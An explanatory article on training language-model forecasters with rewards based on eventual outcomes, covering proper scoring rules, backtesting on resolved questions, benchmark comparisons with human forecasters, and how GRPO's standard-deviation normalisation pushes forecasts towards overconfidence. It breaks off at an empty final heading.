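# Rewarding AI forecasts and advice by their eventual outcomes

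## What it means to reward a forecast or advice by its outcome

Outcome-based training rewards a language model's answer according to what later happens in the world. More commonly, a person, or a second model that imitates people's ratings, scores the answer right away on how good it seems. Researchers have tried outcome rewards on forecasts because a forecast names an event and a date, so anyone can check it afterwards. They have also proposed them for advice, which is harder to score because people act on it and their actions change what can be observed.

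Suppose a café owner asks a model whether to lease a second shop beside a tram line still under construction. The model recommends signing and gives a 95% probability that the line will open before 1 September next year. A rater who reads the answer that afternoon finds it clear, well organised and encouraging, and gives it top marks. A year later the track is unfinished and the shop has no customers. This outcome has no effect on the model's training, because the reward depended only on the rater's approval.

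Approval is a flawed reward because raters can judge only what they can see at the time: whether the reasoning is coherent, whether the tone is confident, and whether the conclusion matches what they already believed. These features correlate somewhat with being right, but an answer can have all of them and still be wrong. Over thousands of examples, training moves the model towards whatever raters score highly. If they score a confident 95% above a hesitant 60%, the model learns to express confidence, even though nobody meant to teach it that. More careful raters can make approval track correctness more closely, but even experts cannot check an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

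An outcome reward depends on what happens, such as whether the line opens by September, rather than on a rater's impression of the answer. But the reward may arrive a year later, and it exists only for questions that a later event settles. A hindsight rating is a middle option in which a person rates the advice after seeing its consequences or a simulation of them.

### Questions and their resolution

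A forecast here means a probability for an event that somebody can later check. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, write the task for a yes-or-no question as

$$\hat{\pi} = \hat{P}(Z = 1 \mid I_t), \qquad t < \tau$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, $I_t$ is the information available before the time $t$ at which the forecaster answers, and $\tau$ is the date on which the question resolves. Resolution is the point at which a stated criterion settles the answer. For the tram line the criterion might be that paying passengers have travelled on it before 1 September, according to the operator's website. The time between making the forecast and its resolution is the horizon, about a year in this case.

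The resolver applies the criterion, and may be a person, a program or another language model. If the operator runs a day of free rides in August and then closes the line again, the resolver has to decide whether the riders counted as paying passengers, and the reward depends on that decision.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. The base rate is the share of comparable questions that resolve "yes", such as the share of past tram projects that opened on schedule.

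A forecaster can do surprisingly well using only base rates, because forecasting tournaments contain many questions about dramatic events, most of which don't happen. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison with the forecasting company Mantic, gives scores for one tournament on the platform Metaculus. On its scale, answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of the equivalent questions had resolved "yes", and a forecaster who answered 18.8% to every new question would have scored 22.3. An open-weight language model with a full research report on each question, but no training in forecasting, scored 38.6.

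A forecaster who always gives the base rate may be well calibrated but of little use, because the forecasts don't separate the events that happen from those that don't. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible, meaning close to 0 or 1, while staying calibrated.

### Scoring a probability

To serve as a reward, a forecast's quality has to become a number. A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring probabilities whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse in expectation. Two strictly proper rules dominate the work on forecasting. For a stated probability $q$ and an outcome $z$ that is 1 or 0, the Brier score is

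$$\text{Brier} = (q - z)^2$$

and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened,

$$\text{Log} = z \ln q + (1 - z)\ln(1 - q)$$

and higher is better.

Take the tram line again and suppose that its true chance of opening on time is 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the line opens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.01 or 0.81, and an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. For a true chance $p$ and a report $q$ the general result is

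$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no report can reduce it. The second term penalizes any report that differs from the true chance, and here it is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The log score also ranks the report of 0.7 higher, with an expected value of about −0.61, compared with −0.76 for 0.9.

Some sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the plain distance between the report and the outcome. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a report of 0.7, 0.34 for 0.9 and 0.30 for 1. A model trained on that reward would learn to answer 0 or 1 to every question.

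The two proper rules differ in how they penalize extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. The Brier score can never exceed 1, so a forecaster who gives 99% to something that fails to happen receives nearly the same penalty as one who gives 99.9% (0.980 against 0.998). The log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9 between those two forecasts and has no lower limit, so a forecaster who calls an event impossible scores negative infinity if it happens.

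Propriety holds only on average. In the tram example, the exaggerated 0.9 gets the better Brier score whenever the line opens, which happens seven times in ten. Small samples of real forecasts have the same problem. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares prices on the betting market Polymarket with forecasts that the company sells, made by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records. In Iowa the superforecasters gave the Democrat 52% and the market gave him 43%. He won, so the Brier scores for that race were about 0.23 and 0.32. Over 16 races the averages were 0.086 and 0.101, assuming the Democrat would also win an undecided race in Alaska. A Republican win there would raise the superforecasters' average by 0.022, to 0.108, which is a bigger change than the 0.015 gap between them and the market.

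### From a score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This suits forecasting because the model doesn't need an ideal answer to copy. The trainers know whether a tram line opened, for example, but not what the right probability would have been a year earlier.

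A rollout is one sampled attempt by the model to answer a question, including its reasoning and final answer. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, two rollouts on the same question may end with forecasts of 55% and 80%. Once the question resolves, one forecast scores better than the other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, uses such comparisons to train the model.

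A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest text in its training data. A model with a mid-2024 cutoff must still forecast the answer to a question that resolved in 2025, even though its trainers already know the outcome. Trainers can therefore use questions that have already resolved and compute the reward immediately, as long as the model doesn't get information from after its cutoff in some other way.

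*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou and colleagues, 2022) introduced Autocast, a set of questions from human forecasting tournaments paired with a corpus of dated news, so that a model could answer questions about past events using only the news available at the time. Autocast held 3,962 true-or-false questions, 929 multiple-choice questions and 812 with numerical answers, according to *AutoCast++* (2023). *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described a system that searches for relevant information, makes several forecasts and combines them, with good forecasts selected for fine-tuning. On questions published after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the system performed nearly as well as the combined forecast of competitive human forecasters. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues applied reinforcement learning on outcomes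 in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, which Thinking Machines cites for promising results with small models.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place, the Hindustan Times reported. Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot alone and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the tournament was open, and its human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests.

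A stricter test exists. In its FutureEval series Metaculus puts the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters, its Pros, and to a team made up of the ten best bots. The organisers hide the Pros' forecasts so that no bot can copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the Pros, where zero would mean equal performance:

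| Season | Bot team against Pros | Pros' lead statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The Pros are still nominally ahead, and the best individual Pros remain very good. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer round. In the spring round, nine of the ten did, according to Metaculus's own analysis. That analysis used 99 shared questions and gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the bot team, so a small lead for either side would fit the data.

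AI systems have also been catching up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* trailed the superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026, the institute was reporting in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

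That claim drew objections, including some from Good Judgment, an interested party. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts. It also suggests that the systems may rely on prediction-market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the leaderboard in August and found that none of 527 entrants had beaten the market price on market questions after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecaster median hadn't either, so the result is stronger evidence that market prices are hard to beat than that either the systems or the superforecasters forecast better.

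ForecastBench's human baseline is old, which is a real defect. FutureEval avoids this because its Pros answer new questions each season, and it also finds AI systems and human forecasters nearly level. Neither benchmark shows how far the AI systems' skill extends. A November 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, based on conversations with the institute's researchers, lists long-range and conditional forecasts among the open problems. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some event or action occurs. About a year earlier, the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Good advice depends on conditional forecasts. The café owner, for example, needs to know how the business would do with and without the lease.

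The tournament results are mostly evidence that research systems built around language models work, not that outcome rewards do. Mantic beat the Metaculus community's combined prediction and most of the professional forecasters in the Fall 2025 Cup, and Thinking Machines states that it did so without fine-tuning. Mantic used off-the-shelf language models in a research system where software agents gathered and summarised material on each question, and a general-purpose model turned the summary into a probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, estimates that a good research system of this kind is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

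A bot's rank therefore depends on the strength of its base model, the quality of its research, and any training its makers added. Measuring the effect of training alone requires comparing the same model before and after training, with the same research and questions. Mantic did this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and training on outcomes raised its score on the Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8.

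## Training on questions that have already resolved

Mantic measured the effect of training by backtesting, which means training or testing a model on past questions while hiding everything published after the forecast date. Five studies published between 2025 and October 2026 train models this way. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the model instead answers open questions and receives its rewards after the questions resolve.

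### From a news archive to a reward

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, first freeze an archive of English-language news at a chosen date. They date articles by each outlet's stated publication time and drop any whose date is missing or unclear. An automated pipeline then uses the archive to write yes-or-no questions about events that should resolve within days or weeks. For example, if the archive ended on 1 October 2024 and held a report about test runs on a new tram line, one question might be whether the line will carry paying passengers before 1 November.

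The model being trained is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. It receives a question and relevant articles from the frozen archive, reasons in writing, and ends with a probability. It does this four times for each question, producing four rollouts to compare.

The resolver, a second model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), reads news from after the freeze and decides whether the event happened. Its weights never change and it never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the rewards but don't teach the forecaster to persuade it. Turtel and colleagues discard any question that the resolver can't settle with high confidence. This all happens before training starts. The finished dataset pairs each question with articles that the forecaster may read and an answer that only the scoring program can access.

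The program then gives each rollout a log score and compares it with the average for its group. Suppose the four forecasts for the tram line are 20%, 35%, 50% and 70%, and the line opens in time. Their log scores are −1.61, −1.05, −0.69 and −0.36, with an average of −0.93. The training algorithm makes the reasoning behind the 50% and 70% forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely. It would do the same even if the true chance of the line opening in time had been 35%. A single question therefore teaches the model very little, and training depends on such errors averaging out over thousands of questions.

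*Future-as-Label* trains a model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to the end of January 2025. It tests the model on 500 later questions from the same pipeline and on 293 that people wrote for Metaculus.

### Why the questions must resolve after the knowledge cutoff

If the model's original training text includes the outcome, the model can recall the answer instead of forecasting it. The reward would then favour confident recall, which fails on questions about the future. The usable questions are therefore those that resolved between the model's knowledge cutoff and the present. Each new base model has a later cutoff, so fewer questions in a fixed set remain usable as models are replaced.

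Developers don't always publish a model's training cutoff. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and found no official cutoff for it. When they asked Qwen3 models for the date, they got inconsistent answers, most often October 2023 or June 2024. They accepted that some of their training questions might be about events before the cutoff, but they tested the model only on events from May 2025 onwards, after its weights were released in April.

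*Future-as-Label* uses the same model family and states that all its training events resolved after the cutoff. Without an official cutoff date, outsiders can't confirm this. Its test forecasts start on 1 February 2025, so some test events may also have happened before the weights were released. Recall would help the untrained model too, which limits how much it distorts a before-and-after comparison, but training could have taught the model to rely more on what it recalls.

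A stricter rule is to treat the release date of the weights as the latest possible cutoff. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model released on 28 July 2025. Its first training forecast is dated 1 August 2025.

The test questions should also come later than the training questions, but Mantic's came from the same period. According to Thinking Machines, Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions came from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. The model was not trained on the test questions themselves. But a research report written for an October training question may mention what happened in May, and the model could have learned some of that during training. Nobody has measured whether this raised its score.

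### Different questions and different evidence

Early work took its questions from prediction markets. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, picked a random date while each was open, and gave a 14-billion-parameter model news headlines from before that date. They later added about 100,000 machine-written questions. They trained the model on the questions in chronological order and used each only once, because a second pass led to severe overfitting, in which the model had in effect learned the outcomes.

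Some later projects found repetition less harmful. Chandak and colleagues made five passes over their data and saw no notable difference between chronological and random order. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, makes two passes over just 1,024 questions, and most of the improvement comes in the first.

Market questions are also slow to write and cluster around a few subjects, such as US politics. A yes-or-no answer can be right for bad reasons, so outcome rewards often reinforce poor reasoning. Chandak and colleagues therefore generated open-ended questions from the news, such as whom Ukraine's parliament would confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives one answer and its confidence in it, and another language model checks whether the answer matches the true one.

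Most of the machine-written questions were unusable. One model wrote about 745,000 candidates from 248,321 articles. A second model rejected those that the article didn't clearly settle, kept at most one per article, and removed hints. More than 40% of the questions selected at that point still contained the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. After all the filters, 52,183 questions remained, or 7%. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, presumably because it learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 filtered only for leaked answers. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, makes the value of filtering its central point.

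The studies also differ in what they give the model before it answers. Chandak and colleagues provide up to five news passages, all published at least a month before the question resolves. Mantic's model receives a full research report and a tool for describing several scenarios, each with its own distribution of dates on which the event might occur. Without the report and the tool, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never scored as high as the untrained model did with them.

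In all of these designs, the model is given the evidence and learns only to turn it into a probability. Ye and colleagues also train the model to find the evidence. Their system, AlphaBet, writes search queries, opens articles and runs small calculations, using an archive that stops at the forecast date. It forecasts each event on several dates, with more news available each time, and all the forecasts are scored against the same result. A question about a May election, for example, might appear in March, in April and on the eve of the vote. These repeated forecasts turn 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks.

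The table gives each model's score before and after training.

| Study | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 Polymarket, about 100,000 generated | 1,265 Polymarket | Brier 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | 293 Metaculus | Brier 0.247 | 0.179 |
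| same | same | same | 500 generated | Brier 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Chandak and colleagues, smaller run | Qwen3-8B | 20,000 open-ended | 207 open-ended | 19.3% correct | 22.4% |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 generated | Metaculus, Q2 2025 | 38.6 points | 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events | 230 Polymarket events | multi-option Brier 0.731 | 0.626 |
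| same | same | same | 343 from the benchmark FutureX | multi-option Brier 0.612 | 0.528 |

The multi-option Brier score adds up the squared errors for all possible answers. It runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question it is twice the ordinary Brier score, so AlphaBet's figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

Every model improved, and several overtook much larger ones. On the Metaculus questions in *Future-as-Label*, the trained 32-billion-parameter model beat an untrained 235-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 0.211. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained 32-billion model did worse, at 0.239, so averaging out random variation doesn't explain the whole gain. Chandak and colleagues trained their final model, OpenForecaster, on all 52,183 questions plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b,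 a model about fifteen times its size, on 302 held-out open-ended questions, but gpt-oss-120b remained well ahead on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

A training recipe that works for one model and test may not work for another. Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster recipe to GLM-4.5-Air. The trained model did better than the untrained one on FutureX (0.583 against 0.612, where lower is better) but worse on the Polymarket events (0.765 against 0.731). They suspect that training on ready-made passages weakened its research, since it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast against the untrained model's 12.4. The output format is also a likely cause, because OpenForecaster names only one answer. The scoring therefore had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other options, and the Polymarket events had about eight options on average.

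Better instructions can also produce part of the gain without any training. Ye and colleagues tested BLF, a method in which the untrained model keeps a running record of its beliefs as it researches, and averaged four of its forecasts. Together, these improved the score on the Polymarket events from 0.731 to 0.671, more than half of AlphaBet's improvement. The gain on FutureX was much smaller, with a score of 0.592 compared with AlphaBet's 0.528.

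### Better searching against better probabilities

Because AlphaBet does its own research, it could improve by finding better articles or by drawing better conclusions from them. Ye and colleagues separated the two by swapping evidence. They saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had each found for the same 797 combinations of event and date. They then gave one set or the other to four models that couldn't search, and asked for forecasts. In a further condition, the models saw only the question. These are the resulting multi-option Brier scores:

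| Model making the forecast | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four models forecast better from AlphaBet's articles. Two of them come from other companies and had no part in the training, so the articles must be more useful in general, not just better suited to AlphaBet. But the improvement is small, between 0.011 and 0.016. With the articles held fixed, replacing the untrained model with AlphaBet improves the score by about 0.06. Replacing both the model and its articles improves the score by 0.074 in total, and better articles account for only about a fifth of that.

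In the column without articles, where the models saw only the question, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every option the same probability. AlphaBet scored 0.765, about the same as equal probabilities would. So much of what the model learned in training was to avoid confident guesses without evidence. It also learned to use evidence better. The untrained model's articles improved AlphaBet's score by 0.123 and the untrained model's score by 0.099.

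The swaps don't explain the whole effect, since AlphaBet's full gain was 0.105 when both systems did their own research and could run calculations.

Training on several forecast dates per event also helped. A version of AlphaBet that trained on one date per event scored 0.668, worse than the full version's 0.626. The difference was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed and only 0.017 in the last three days. Both versions had the same computing budget per training step, but the full one trained on nearly four times as many different tasks, so its advantage may come from variety as much as from following a single event over time. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next did not improve the forecasts further.

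### How much of the gain is a learned base rate

A model can improve its Brier score just by learning how often questions of this kind resolve "yes". If a share $b$ of the questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who always answers $b$ gets an average Brier score of $b(1-b)$. At Metaculus's earlier rate of 18.8%, this is 0.153. The trained models in the two studies by Turtel and colleagues scored 0.190 and 0.179, so a forecaster who always answered 18.8% would have beaten both if the same rate held in their test sets.

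Neither study reports what share of its questions resolved "yes" or includes a constant forecast among its baselines. The constant forecast would match the score of 0.179 if about 23% of questions resolved "yes", and the score of 0.190 if about 25.5% did. With fewer "yes" outcomes, it would score better. Rates this low are quite plausible for Metaculus. On Mantic's test questions, always answering 18.8% earned 22.3 points, which implies that about 23% of them resolved "yes". The untrained models' poor scores are another reason for suspicion. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, almost the same as answering 50% every time. Moving its forecasts towards the base rate would have improved its score substantially on its own.

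To see how much more than this the models learned, it helps to split the Brier score into parts. If one groups forecasts by their stated probability, the average score is approximately

$$\text{Brier} = b(1-b) + M - D,$$

where $M$ is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events in each group happened, and $D$ measures how far the groups differ from one another in that frequency. A constant forecast at the base rate has $M = 0$ and $D = 0$. Learning the base rate can lower $M$, but only telling likely events from unlikely ones can raise $D$.

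The studies report expected calibration error, the average size of the gap without squaring, so squaring it gives a rough value for $M$. In *Future-as-Label* the error fell from 0.218 to 0.104 on the Metaculus questions, so $M$ would have dropped from about 0.047 to 0.011. That is roughly half of the total improvement of 0.068, and the rest would have to come from better separation of events. In the 2025 study the error fell from 0.089 to 0.062, which accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement. These estimates assume the gap is about the same size at every probability. If a few very bad forecasts caused most of the error, calibration would explain more of the gain.

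Mantic's result is less open to this objection. Its model scored 38.6 points before training, well above the roughly 23 available from giving the best constant answer. The 7.2 points it gained in training may still include some correction of over- or underconfidence, but the model could already distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, so it can't have gained much from learning the overall rate alone.

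Open-ended questions have no "yes" rate, but a model can still learn how often its own guesses are right. Chandak and colleagues award $1-(1-q)^2$ for a correct answer given with confidence $q$ and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. A model that is right in a share $a$ of cases and always states $a$ as its confidence averages $a^2$. In their run on 20,000 open-ended questions, the score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. The untrained model was right 19.3% of the time and could have scored 0.037 by stating 19.3% confidence in every guess, so this correction alone would account for almost half of the gain. The trained model was right 22.4% of the time, which would score 0.050 with constant confidence. Its actual score was clearly higher, so its confidence carried some information about which guesses were better.

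*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports AUC-ROC, a measure that a model can't improve just by learning the base rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. A forecaster who gives every event the same probability scores 0.5. On 965 held-out questions, a model trained on the Brier score had the highest AUC-ROC of all the models compared, including the untrained one. The study tested only Brier score differences for significance, so the AUC-ROC result is weaker support than it might appear.

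### Transfer to other questions and benchmarks

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether training on one form of question improves forecasts on another. Training on 20,000 open-ended questions did not improve the model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions did, but it barely helped with open-ended ones, raising the score from −0.009 to 0.004. A mix of 10,000 of each gave the best compromise. One possible explanation for this pattern is that yes-or-no training mostly taught the model how such questions tend to resolve. Another is that the model already knew many of the answers, since the yes-or-no questions came from the prediction market Manifold and went back five years. Training on questions it could already answer would have rewarded memory and taught it little about forecasting.

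Calibration transferred more widely. OpenForecaster was trained only on forecasting, but it also became better calibrated, without access to search, on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which contain difficult exam questions. A program can use this calibration to substitute "I do not know" for any answer with less than 10% confidence. Like the scores without articles in AlphaBet's evidence swaps, this transfer suggests that outcome rewards teach a general habit of avoiding overconfidence, which is valuable but different from learning more about the future.

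The evidence on consistency is mixed. A consistent forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance should give its opposite 70%. Chandak and colleagues ran ten such checks on questions resolving as late as 2028. They report 44% fewer violations on one measure and 19% fewer on another in the main text, but the detailed results in their appendix show reductions of 15% and 4%. The lower figures are safer to rely on because the appendix lists the results of every check. In those results, the trained model did much better at combining events with "and", but its violations for an event and its opposite grew by 46% on the first measure.

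### The gap to market prices

On the Polymarket questions in the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, market prices at the time of each forecast had a Brier score of 0.151. Training improved the model's score from 0.215 to 0.190, which closed about two-fifths of the gap. AlphaBet also still trails the crowd. Ye and colleagues found that, before training, the model typically gave the option that eventually happened about half the probability that the crowd gave it on the same date. After training, it gave about two-thirds as much as the crowd, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did only slightly better. Traders may have known things that weren't in an archive of English-language news, so this gap may reflect missing information as well as missing skill.

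A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still add information if its errors differ from the market's. Turtel and colleagues tested this by simulating a one-share bet on every question, with an extra cent per bet for costs. The trained model made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433, while OpenAI's o1 made $39. Almost all the trained model's profit came from markets priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were near 0% or 100%, the model did no better than chance.

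Even this profit could partly come from a base rate. A forecaster that always answered 18.8% would bet on "no" in every market priced between 40% and 60%, and would also make money if those markets resolved "no" more often than their prices implied. The simulation doesn't include such a forecaster for comparison. It also assumes that a trader can always buy at the last quoted price, which is reasonable for one share but not for large sums. Xu and colleagues point out that OpenForecaster hasn't been tested with real money. It also hasn't competed in a tournament against expert forecasters.

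## How a forecast's score changes the model

A rollout can contain thousands of words of reasoning and dozens of searches, but it gets a single score, which depends mainly on the final probability and doesn't show which steps helped. GRPO handles this by comparing whole rollouts on the same question and making the higher-scoring ones more likely.

### From one score to every word

The training program samples a group of $G$ rollouts, gives each a reward $R_i$, and subtracts the group's average:

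$$A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of rollout $i$. In the earlier tram example, where forecasts of 20%, 35%, 50% and 70% earned an average log score of −0.93, the advantages are −0.68, −0.12, 0.23 and 0.57. The program then changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is the text of rollout $i$ and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the probability that the model produces that text. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which a change of weights raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage therefore makes the text more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage pushes harder.

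The update applies the same advantage to every token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, including those in its reasoning, search queries and final number. A useful search becomes less likely if its rollout ends in a poor forecast. Training needs many comparisons to separate the useful steps from the harmful ones. In AlphaBet's version with notes, each date's score affects only the text written for that date, so a note gets no credit for improving a later forecast. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why the notes didn't help.

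Subtracting the average reward makes training less noisy. Brier and log rewards are never above zero, so without the subtraction, training would make every rollout less likely, and the model would learn only from differences in how much less likely each became. Ye and colleagues prove that the subtraction multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction, so a proper score stays proper. With the subtraction, though, the model learns nothing from a question on which all the rollouts give the same forecast.

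### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks a proper score

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that every question on which the rollouts' rewards differ produces an update of similar size. This is harmful for forecasts because the spread of the rewards depends on which outcome occurred.

Suppose the tram line's true chance of opening is 70% and all the rollouts give forecasts close to 70%. Under a Brier reward, raising the forecast by one percentage point gains about 0.006 if the line opens and loses about 0.014 if it doesn't. The gain comes seven times in ten and the loss three times in ten, so they cancel and the model stays at 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong, but the upward ones are more frequent, so the forecasts rise.

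Ye and colleagues work out where the forecasts are heading. For a large group of rollouts based on the same evidence, the divided update behaves at each moment as if the chance of outcome $k$ were not its true value $p_k$ but

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{p_k/(\sigma_k + \epsilon)}{\sum_j p_j/(\sigma_j + \epsilon)}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards across rollouts if outcome $k$ occurs, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if all the $\sigma_k$ are equal.

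For a yes-or-no question with true chance $p$, let the reports cluster tightly around $q$ with a standard deviation $s$ that is still much larger than $\epsilon$. The Brier reward has slope $2(1-q)$ if the event happens and $-2q$ if it doesn't, so $\sigma_1 \approx 2(1-q)s$ and $\sigma_0 \approx 2qs$. Substituting these gives

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 0.7, the target is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. When the reports reach 0.845, the target is 0.927, and when they reach 0.927, it is 0.967. The target stays above the reports until they reach 1. If an event's true chance is below 50%, the reports fall to 0 in the same way, so the model becomes certain of whichever outcome is more likely.

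Switching to the log score doesn't help, because its slopes, $1/q$ and $-1/(1-q)$, have sizes in the same ratio as the Brier score's and so give the same target. With more than two outcomes, the distortion is less predictable. Ye and colleagues show that it can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one option to another.

### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compared the two versions of GRPO on artificial and real data. The artificial data consisted of 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of "yes". A minimal model with no written reasoning learned to report a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. With the division, it learned to report 99% for every category whose true chance was above 50% and 1% for every category below. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared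 with 0.002 without the division. The larger error is about what this behaviour should produce if the true chances are spread evenly, because those above 50% would average 75%, which is 24 points below 99%.

On the real data, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity in cells, and laboratory experiments supplied the outcomes. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly differed, at 67% and 68%, so anyone who monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. The reward on validation questions began to fall early in the run with the division, and Bereket and Leskovec deliberately evaluated a late version of the model, so 0.292 is the error at the end of such training rather than the lowest it can reach.

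Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, don't divide by the standard deviation. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others. Both produced calibration errors of 0.04 or less on the gene data, which is further evidence that the division causes the overconfidence.

Bereket and Leskovec trained models only on log rewards. For the Brier score, they calculated the advantages without training a model and found the same bias. Ye and colleagues later trained GLM-4.5-Air on real forecasting questions with each reward. The table gives the multi-option Brier scores (lower is better) at training step 39.

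| Training reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. With the Brier reward, about half of the gap comes from answers the program couldn't use, which get the worst possible score. There were 121 of these among 3,188 forecasts with the division and 3 without it. With the log reward, the counts were 10 and 13, so almost the whole gap comes from the probabilities themselves. Accuracy again did not differ significantly. Training with the division mainly hurt calibration, as expected from the derivation for a model that turns a justified 70% into 95%.

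Ye and colleagues leave out the division in AlphaBet. Chandak and colleagues also leave it out in OpenForecaster, but for a different reason. They say updates are more stable without it when the rewards vary little.

### Brier or log rewards

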